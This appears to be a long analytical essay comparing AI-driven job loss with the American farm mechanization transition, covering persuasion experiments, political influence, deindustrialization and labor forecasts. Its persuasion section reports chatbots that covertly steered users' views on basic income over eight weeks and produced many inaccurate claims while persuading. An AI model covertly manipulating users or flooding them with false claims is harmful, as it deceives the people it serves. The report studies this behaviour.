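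Signing a petition is closer to political action than moving a slider on a survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so AI may help an interest group rally its members even where it converts few opponents.

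### What made the chatbots persuasive

Chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of facts, or what looked like facts. In the 2025 *Science* study, telling chatbots to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction to persuade. Some subtler techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Extra training also helped. A small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once a second model picked its most promising draft replies.

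Speed gave the AI its advantage over the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

The extra facts were often wrong. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to assess 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and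 that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, since a model instructed to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Science News reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on both 2025 studies, thinks a chatbot pushed to supply ever more facts eventually runs out of good ones. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in the election study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to rely on facts.

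In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whether listeners felt that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Someone who asks a chatbot whether farm workers found new jobs could receive thirty claims in ten minutes and need days to check them.

Many people have worried more about messages tailored to the individual. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that the participant moved closer to its side were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time.

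The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that statement in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). In the much larger *Science* study, personalization added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data may help a little, but a campaign doesn't need it to persuade people.

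### Getting people to listen

These experiments paid people to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. Participants had a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot tried to change some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of those had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

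| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change in the first column is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. The estimated effect on people who encountered the chatbot's arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden attempt included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

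People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would also risk losing customers or getting caught by outsiders who test its chatbot with the same questions every week.

Political conversations with AI are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just before the final month of the midterm campaign.

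The effects of a persuasive conversation also fade:

| Persuader | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on British political issues | One month | 36–42% | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
| Chatbots, on American candidates | One month | About a third | News Central TV |
| AI, on British political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |
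| People, on the same issues | 5 to 10 months | 5% | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |

Suppose a campaign gets 2 percent of voters to have a conversation that moves support by 10 percentage points among them, and a third of the effect lasts until election day:

0.02 × 10 × ⅓ = 0.07 percentage points

That would rarely change an election result, though in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. The estimate would rise if many more people relied on chatbots for political advice, or if a campaign repeated the conversation shortly before the vote.

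### From opinions to laws

The experiments measured opinions, signatures and small donations. None measured whether AI changed a law, so any claim that it will alter how governments respond to job losses is an inference. That inference holds only if AI reaches enough people, the effect lasts, politicians act on the change in opinion, and the other side doesn't cancel it out with its own chatbots. Unions and charities can use AI too, and it might help them most, since they can't afford many professional persuaders.

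Equal access to AI would not make the contest entirely fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the leading models can decide which positions their products argue for. No tractor maker had similar control over what farmers heard about a farm bill. AI companies also have an interest in how governments treat displaced workers. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly for this reason, since a nonprofit chaired by Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

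People may become harder to persuade if they suspect a motive. The title of an October 2026 article sums up its finding: *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Knowing only that a machine wrote an argument seems to offer little protection, because labeling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in past research.

### How farmers kept their political influence

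American farmers remained politically powerful long after most of the country had stopped farming, partly because electoral districts did not keep up with where people lived. After the 1920 census found for the first time that most Americans lived in towns and cities, Congress did not reassign seats in the House of Representatives for the rest of the decade, the only time it has failed to do so after a census. Many state legislatures also kept old district boundaries as people moved away from the countryside. In the early 1960s, Jefferson County, Alabama, which includes Birmingham, had more than 600,000 people but only one state senator, the same number as Lowndes County, which had about 15,000 people.

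The Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that both chambers of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population. Political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder later estimated that the resulting changes shifted about $7 billion a year in state money toward counties that had been underrepresented. Rural areas had held more than their share of seats, and those seats had brought them more state money. Rural voters still have an advantage in the U.S. Senate, where every state gets two members regardless of population.

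Farmers were also well organized. The American Farm Bureau Federation, founded in 1919, grew out of county groups that worked with government farm advisers, so it had members and local offices across the country. As farmers became fewer, each had more to gain from a given subsidy. If a program costs $20 billion a year, it costs 130 million households an average of about $150 each, but pays two million farms an average of $10,000 each. Few households will write to Congress over $150. Since 1973, Congress has also usually combined farm subsidies and food aid for poor families in one bill, which gives urban members a reason to vote for it.

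Owning land gave farmers a lasting stake in these policies. Subsidies tend to raise the price of farmland, so someone who has just bought land at the higher price stands to lose a lot if Congress repeals them. Federal payments began with the 1933 farm act and have continued ever since. In 2020, when the government was compensating farmers for the pandemic and a trade dispute, payments came to about $46 billion, nearly half of net farm income. The European Union spends around a third of its budget on agriculture, which employs about 4 percent of its workers.

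But the farmers who kept this influence were mostly those who kept their land. Congress left farm laborers out of the 1935 law that protected union organizing, and out of the federal minimum wage until 1966. Most Black sharecroppers in the South couldn't vote. The people who lost their livelihoods to the mechanical cotton picker had little influence before it arrived, and the subsidies paid to their former landlords gave them none.

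Office workers are numerous, educated and used to voting, which would help them politically if AI displaced them. But many live in big cities, where district boundaries are unlikely to favor them. They also have no common asset like land to defend, and an accountant and a junior lawyer may not see themselves as part of the same group.

Farmers kept their political power even as their numbers fell, but the country still needed the food they grew. We therefore can't tell from their history what would happen to people whose work nobody needed.

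### Whether citizens need economic leverage

Amodei fears that people would lose their political influence if AI did the work, because, he argues, democracy depends on an economy that can't run without the population as a whole. A small group of very rich people could then control policy, and everyone else would have no economic means of resisting. He worries that this has already begun, noting that Elon Musk's fortune of roughly $700 billion is larger relative to the American economy than John D. Rockefeller's was in the Gilded Age.

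*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, arguing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work. A government that neglects its citizens' health and schooling ends up with a weaker economy and less tax revenue. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, it would have much less incentive to look after its citizens, and workers would also lose the power to strike.

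On this account, companies and governments that hand decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, and the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose all control of their future, and perhaps the means to survive, even if nobody seizes power and no AI system wants it.

The first part of the argument has some historical support. Tech Policy Press' *When we are no longer needed* points out that democracy spread in the United States and Britain as industrial employers came to depend on educated workers, who gained bargaining power. But the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, and many people also won the vote for other reasons, including wars and long campaigns by women.

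Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If oil is a guide to AI, countries with strong institutions may be safer than Amodei fears, though even Norway still needs its people to work.

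Kenworthy observes in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* that countries with a GDP per person above $10,000 have hardly ever lost democracy once they established it. This is good evidence against expecting democracy to collapse after an ordinary recession or a rise in inequality, but weaker evidence about an economy run by AI, since every country in the record depended on human labor.

Pensioners are a better counterexample than farmers, because most of them don't work. In Britain's 2019 general election, 74 percent of people aged 65 and over voted, compared with 47 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to Outlook Business' *How ageing democracies became fiscally paralysed*. In 2024 a new Labour government took a winter heating payment of £200 or £300 away from most pensioners. CSPA, a pensioners' organization, says the decision contributed to Labour's fall in the polls and angered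 pensioners' relatives too. The government restored the payment to most pensioners the following year. A summary of research in The Political Quarterly argues that aging electorates raise pension spending at the expense of investment in the future.

Pensioners' influence, however, may depend on more than their votes. A reply in The Political Quarterly warns against treating older people as a bloc that always gets what it wants. It notes that low inflation, a policy often credited to pensioners, also suited many businesses and owners of capital. Working people also have reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old. And pensioners live under a government that still depends on everyone else's taxes and labor. They show that people can keep political power without working as long as elections decide who governs. Amodei worries that elections would matter less if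 the government could do without nearly everyone.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence in this way but doubts that all of humanity would. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income from them goes to people, and the heads of governments and AI companies have strong reasons to keep control. The more likely result is that a few people end up with most of the power. This is a strong objection to the prediction that everyone loses control, but displaced office workers who own none of the AI systems could still lose their influence.

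The post also argues that a gradual loss of influence would give people time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could give governments more influence over people's beliefs, making it harder for people to organize. Experiments so far give this reply only limited support, because chatbots changed minds mainly when people agreed to discuss politics with them. Companies that grow rich from AI could still influence governments through lobbying and campaign donations, as landowners and manufacturers did before them.

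## What the comparison can contribute to a forecast

A planner can estimate the cost of a new railway by adding up the items in its budget or by looking up how far past railways went over theirs. Forecasters call the second method reference class forecasting, and it grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. The forecaster takes a starting estimate from how often each outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class, then adjusts for whatever is different about the new case.

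Someone who expects AI to turn out well because the American farm transition did is using a reference class of one. A traditional formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how little a single case can support:

chance of another success = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one success in one case gives a two-in-three chance of success in the next. Twelve successes in twelve cases would raise that to 13 in 14, or 93 percent. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke studied twelve countries, but all of them are industrialized. A country where people left the land and stayed poor could not have been in the sample, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

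### Countries that urbanized without industry

In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2015) compared manufacturing jobs in 42 countries from around 1950 to 2012. As a country grows richer, manufacturing's share of employment usually rises and then falls. Since 1990, the fall has begun at about a third of the previous income level. Manufacturing's share peaked at an income per person of around $14,000 (in 1990 dollars) in Britain, Sweden and Italy, but at around $700 in India and many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

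Latin America lost the most manufacturing jobs, after allowing for income and population, while Asian countries largely avoided such losses. In African cities, migrants from the countryside crowded into what Rodrik calls "petty services". Software and finance pay better, but jobs in them require more education than most of these migrants have.

Rodrik blames trade more than technology for the losses in poor countries. A small country sells at world prices, so a factory there that becomes more productive can sell more and hire more. But when these countries opened their markets, their factories had to compete with falling prices caused by better machinery elsewhere. A worker can therefore lose a job because of a machine in another country. In the same way, a call center in Manila could lose its contracts because an American client bought an AI system, even if no Philippine company used one.

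*A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, which covers 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, finds that manufacturing has recovered in several middle-income countries since the 2000s. Many low-income countries in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa also industrialized, although unregistered firms seem to have done much of the hiring in Africa.

*Urbanization with and without Industrialization* (Gollin, Jedwab and Vollrath, 2015) covers 116 developing countries from 1960 to 2010. Nigeria is about as urban as China but has far less industry. Countries that exported more oil, minerals or other natural resources tended to have a larger share of their people in cities, by about 13 percentage points for a typical difference in exports. Many of these city residents worked in shops, transport, government and personal services. The paper calls such places "consumption cities", as opposed to "production cities" that make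 goods or sell services to the rest of the world. Brookings lists premature deindustrialization as another way consumption cities can develop.

In their model, resources bring in money without anyone working for it. People spend some of it on imported food and goods, and some on things that can't be imported, such as taxi rides and haircuts. Workers move to the city to provide those. At a given level of income, cities in resource-exporting countries had more poverty and more people in slums. The exporters were still better off overall than other developing countries, because the resources had made them richer.

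A country that earned much of its income from data centers would be in a similar position. People would probably find work serving whoever received that income, and their living standards would depend on how many people received it.

Neither study is about farm machines pushing people off the land, so neither can replace the American case. But a migrant with no savings or unemployment benefit has to earn something, so people who left farms may have found other work in both Lagos and Chicago, even if their pay differed. A forecast about AI should therefore cover pay as well as employment.

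The United States has schools, savings and unemployment insurance that poor countries lack, so its own history deserves more weight. The other cases still matter. Suppose people who left farming ended up in better-paid work in 90 percent of rich countries and 40 percent of the rest. A forecaster who gives the rich countries three quarters of the weight would start from:

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5 percent

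These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real ones.

### The same loss in five years instead of thirty

Farming's share of American employment fell by 14 points between 1930 and 1960, the main tractor years. Suppose AI displaced 14 percent of workers in five years:

14 ÷ 5 = 2.8 percentage points a year

That is six times the pace of the tractor years, and about four and a half times the pace of 1900 to 1930, when farming's share fell fastest. It is also more than twice South Korea's pace after 1965.

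*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that 6.9 million Americans, or 4.0 percent of the labor force, were unemployed in November 2026. That means about 166 million had jobs, and 2.8 percent of them a year is 4.6 million people.

Job losses from AI can be harder to recover from than ordinary turnover, even if there are fewer of them. In a typical recent year, Americans have left more than 60 million jobs, around 20 million of them through layoffs or firings, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most departures leave a vacancy. When a nurse quits to join another hospital, the first hospital still needs a nurse. Even a cook who loses his job because a restaurant closes can usually cook somewhere else. But if AI displaces translators, most employers of translators will cut back at about the same time, and the people who lose their jobs will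 need a different occupation.

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), the economist Guy Berger expects a lot of gross disruption, meaning that many people will have to change roles or industries, often unpleasantly. But he is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 that lasts longer.

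The effect on unemployment depends on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs:

extra unemployed people = people displaced per year × average wait in years

The table adds the result to November's rate of 4.0 percent. This assumes that displacement is steady, everyone keeps looking for work, and nothing else changes.

| Average wait for a new job | Unemployment if 14% lose their jobs over 30 years | Unemployment if 14% lose their jobs over 5 years |
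|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 1 year | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 2 years | 4.9% | 9.4% |

At the slower pace, even a two-year wait adds less than a point. At the faster pace, the wait matters much more, and it would probably also be longer because more people would be competing for the same openings.

In 2025 Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. In this example, it would reach 10 percent if displaced workers took an average of a little over two years to find another job. It would not reach 20 percent even if none of them found one, because unemployment would then be only about 17 percent. For it to reach 20 percent, AI would have to displace more than 14 percent of workers, or something else would have to raise unemployment as well.

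Displacement is also unlikely to be steady. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. One in 11 American workers is about 15 million people. If a third of them lost their jobs in one recession year and were still looking for work at the end of it, they would add almost three percentage points to the unemployment rate, on top of the usual recession rise.

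Job losses in the next recession could be hard to interpret. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of that recession, and that the most common forecast for its start is 2029 or later. If AI spending did collapse, some people would lose their jobs because companies had stopped building data centers, and others because their employers were automating to save money.

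### What each difference should change

Much of the argument about the farm comparison is over whether AI is "different". A forecaster needs to know which number each difference changes.

| Difference from farm machinery | Quantity it should change most | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads faster | Peak unemployment | Higher, because more people look for work at once |
| AI can do more kinds of work | Pay in displaced workers' next jobs | Lower, because AI also competes for those jobs |
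| A few companies own the leading systems | Labor share, and who receives the rest of national income | Less for workers, more for a small group of owners |
| AI can persuade | Policy response | Uncertain, because both sides can use it |
| AI helps to develop AI | Range of the whole forecast | Wider |

Keeping quantities such as speed and breadth separate helps a forecaster avoid counting the same difference several times. Rapid change alone is a reason to expect a worse few years, but a weak reason to expect low wages in 2060. If AI can do a broad range of work, it could hold wages down for decades, even if it spread too slowly to raise unemployment much.

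For ownership, a forecaster needs a second figure besides the labor share, for how widely people own the machines.

Persuasion should mostly make a forecaster less sure how governments will respond, because no experiment has yet measured its effect on policy.

AI's role in its own development affects every row, and METR's range for how much this speeds up progress is already wide. A forecaster who had expected unemployment of between 4 and 7 percent in 2035 should widen that range more than they move the central estimate. Faster progress could displace many people by then, but it could also make medicine and housing cheaper and create demand for other work.

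### What economists and forecasters expect

In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of prominent American economists whether the use of AI over ten years would cause "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries". Weighted by confidence, 9 percent agreed, 23 percent disagreed, 2 percent strongly disagreed and almost two thirds were uncertain (Clark Center, *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*). Iván Werning of MIT noted in his comment that earlier automation had not led to high overall unemployment, but added that this technology might be different.

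The panel was more worried about pay. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that more than half agreed AI would reduce the earnings potential of "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers", while 13 percent disagreed. Nearly 70 percent expected AI to make the returns to education much less certain. Acemoglu, who was unsure about high-skilled pay, thinks displaced professionals may adapt and take jobs from less skilled workers.

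The word "substantial" makes these answers hard to score. If unemployment rises by two points by 2036, economists who agreed and those who disagreed could both say they were right. Berger's comparison with 2009 to 2013 is easier to check.

Economists expect little change in unemployment in the near term. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed economists in the middle of the year. On average, they expected unemployment of about 4.4 percent at the end of 2026 and in mid-2027. The most optimistic quarter of them expected it to ease toward 4 percent by mid-2027, and the most pessimistic quarter expected about 4.7 percent. Unemployment had already reached 4.0 percent by November, but the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month. One bank economist whom Carbonaro quotes explains that an aging workforce and lower immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment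 low.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and members of the public to forecast labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It is currently about 62 percent. When unemployed people give up looking for work, the unemployment rate no longer counts them, but labor force participation falls.

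Participants gave one forecast that took everything into account, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 60% | 54% |
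| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 60% | 57.7% |

Much of the expected decline in labor force participation comes from an aging population rather than AI. Economists expect participation to fall to 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, they expect it to be 4.2 points lower, a difference of roughly 10 million workers.

The economists' median forecasts are very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues combined their full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80 percent of the distribution ran from about 45 to 65 percent of adults in the labor force. At 65 percent, more adults would be in the labor force than now, while at 45 percent, tens of millions would have left it.

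The economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Many justified modest growth forecasts by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Because these forecasts already draw on historical precedents, adjusting the economists' median forecast toward the farm transition would partly count the same kind of evidence twice.

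### Predicting AI and predicting jobs

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the AI writer Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

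Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The median forecast was also reasonably close on most other tests, though it was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd's conclusion is stronger for 2026, especially for mathematics.

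On jobs, he and most other forecasters expected no large effect by now, and there hasn't been one. So people who badly underestimated AI's abilities were right about employment. They don't deserve much credit, since a forecast that total employment will look normal in 18 months is nearly always right. But the record shows that an accurate forecast of test scores would not have produced an accurate forecast of layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring and little firing.

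Todd's scores are still a reason to take rapid progress more seriously. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave it an average probability of only 14 percent, before most of the advances of 2026. Suppose a forecaster raises that to 50 percent but keeps the economists' views about what each scenario would do to jobs. Treating their medians as averages, participation in 2050 would be about 58.8 percent without rapid progress and 55.0 percent with it. The change in the forecast is:

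(0.50 − 0.14) × (58.8 − 55.0) = 1.4 percentage points

Even a large change of mind about AI's abilities changes this forecast only slightly. A forecaster who expects a much worse outcome has to disagree with the economists about what capable AI would do to jobs, and the accuracy of past forecasts of test scores does little to settle that disagreement.

### Evidence that should change a forecast

The reassuring view would gain support if employers began hiring young people again in the occupations where AI use is heaviest, while that use kept growing. It would gain more support if people who had lost jobs to AI earned about as much three years later as they had before.

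The view that the farm transition is a warning would gain support if output per worker grew much faster than real wages for several years while jobs were plentiful. Real wages fell in the year to November 2026, as hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent and inflation was near 4 percent. One bad year is weak evidence, since prices can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The view would also gain support if graduates who started in lower-paying work because of AI were still in it in their thirties.

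If the comparison fails, we would expect to see things that never happened in the farm transition. Companies would automate new occupations before many people had entered them. Displaced workers would move to a second occupation and lose that job to AI too. Labor force participation would fall even during a boom among people aged 25 to 54, whose participation is less affected by population aging. In the economists' rapid scenario, growth averages 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s while participation falls to 59.3 percent by the start of 2030, so a decline during a boom could be visible within a few years.

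Much of the evidence that attracts attention fits all three views. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Employers would hire fewer people if AI were about to replace most workers, but also if they were unsure about the economy or were reorganizing before they expanded. Brookings warns that occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how much employers overhired for them during the pandemic, how suitable they are for remote work, and how much they depend on immigrants.

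A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how likely an observation would be under each view. In the next table, the percentages are invented, and the forecaster starts by giving each view a one-in-three chance.

| View | Chance of another year of weak hiring | Belief after seeing it | Chance that participation at ages 25 to 54 falls sharply in a boom | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
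| The comparison reassures | 50% | 28% | 2% | 4% |
| The comparison warns | 60% | 33% | 8% | 16% |
| The comparison fails | 70% | 39% | 40% | 80% |

Weak hiring barely changes the forecaster's mind about whether the comparison holds, because it is fairly likely either way. A sharp fall in labor force participation during an economic boom changes it a great deal, because that would be much less likely if the comparison holds than if it fails. This is true even though the forecaster who thinks the comparison fails gave such a fall less than an even chance.
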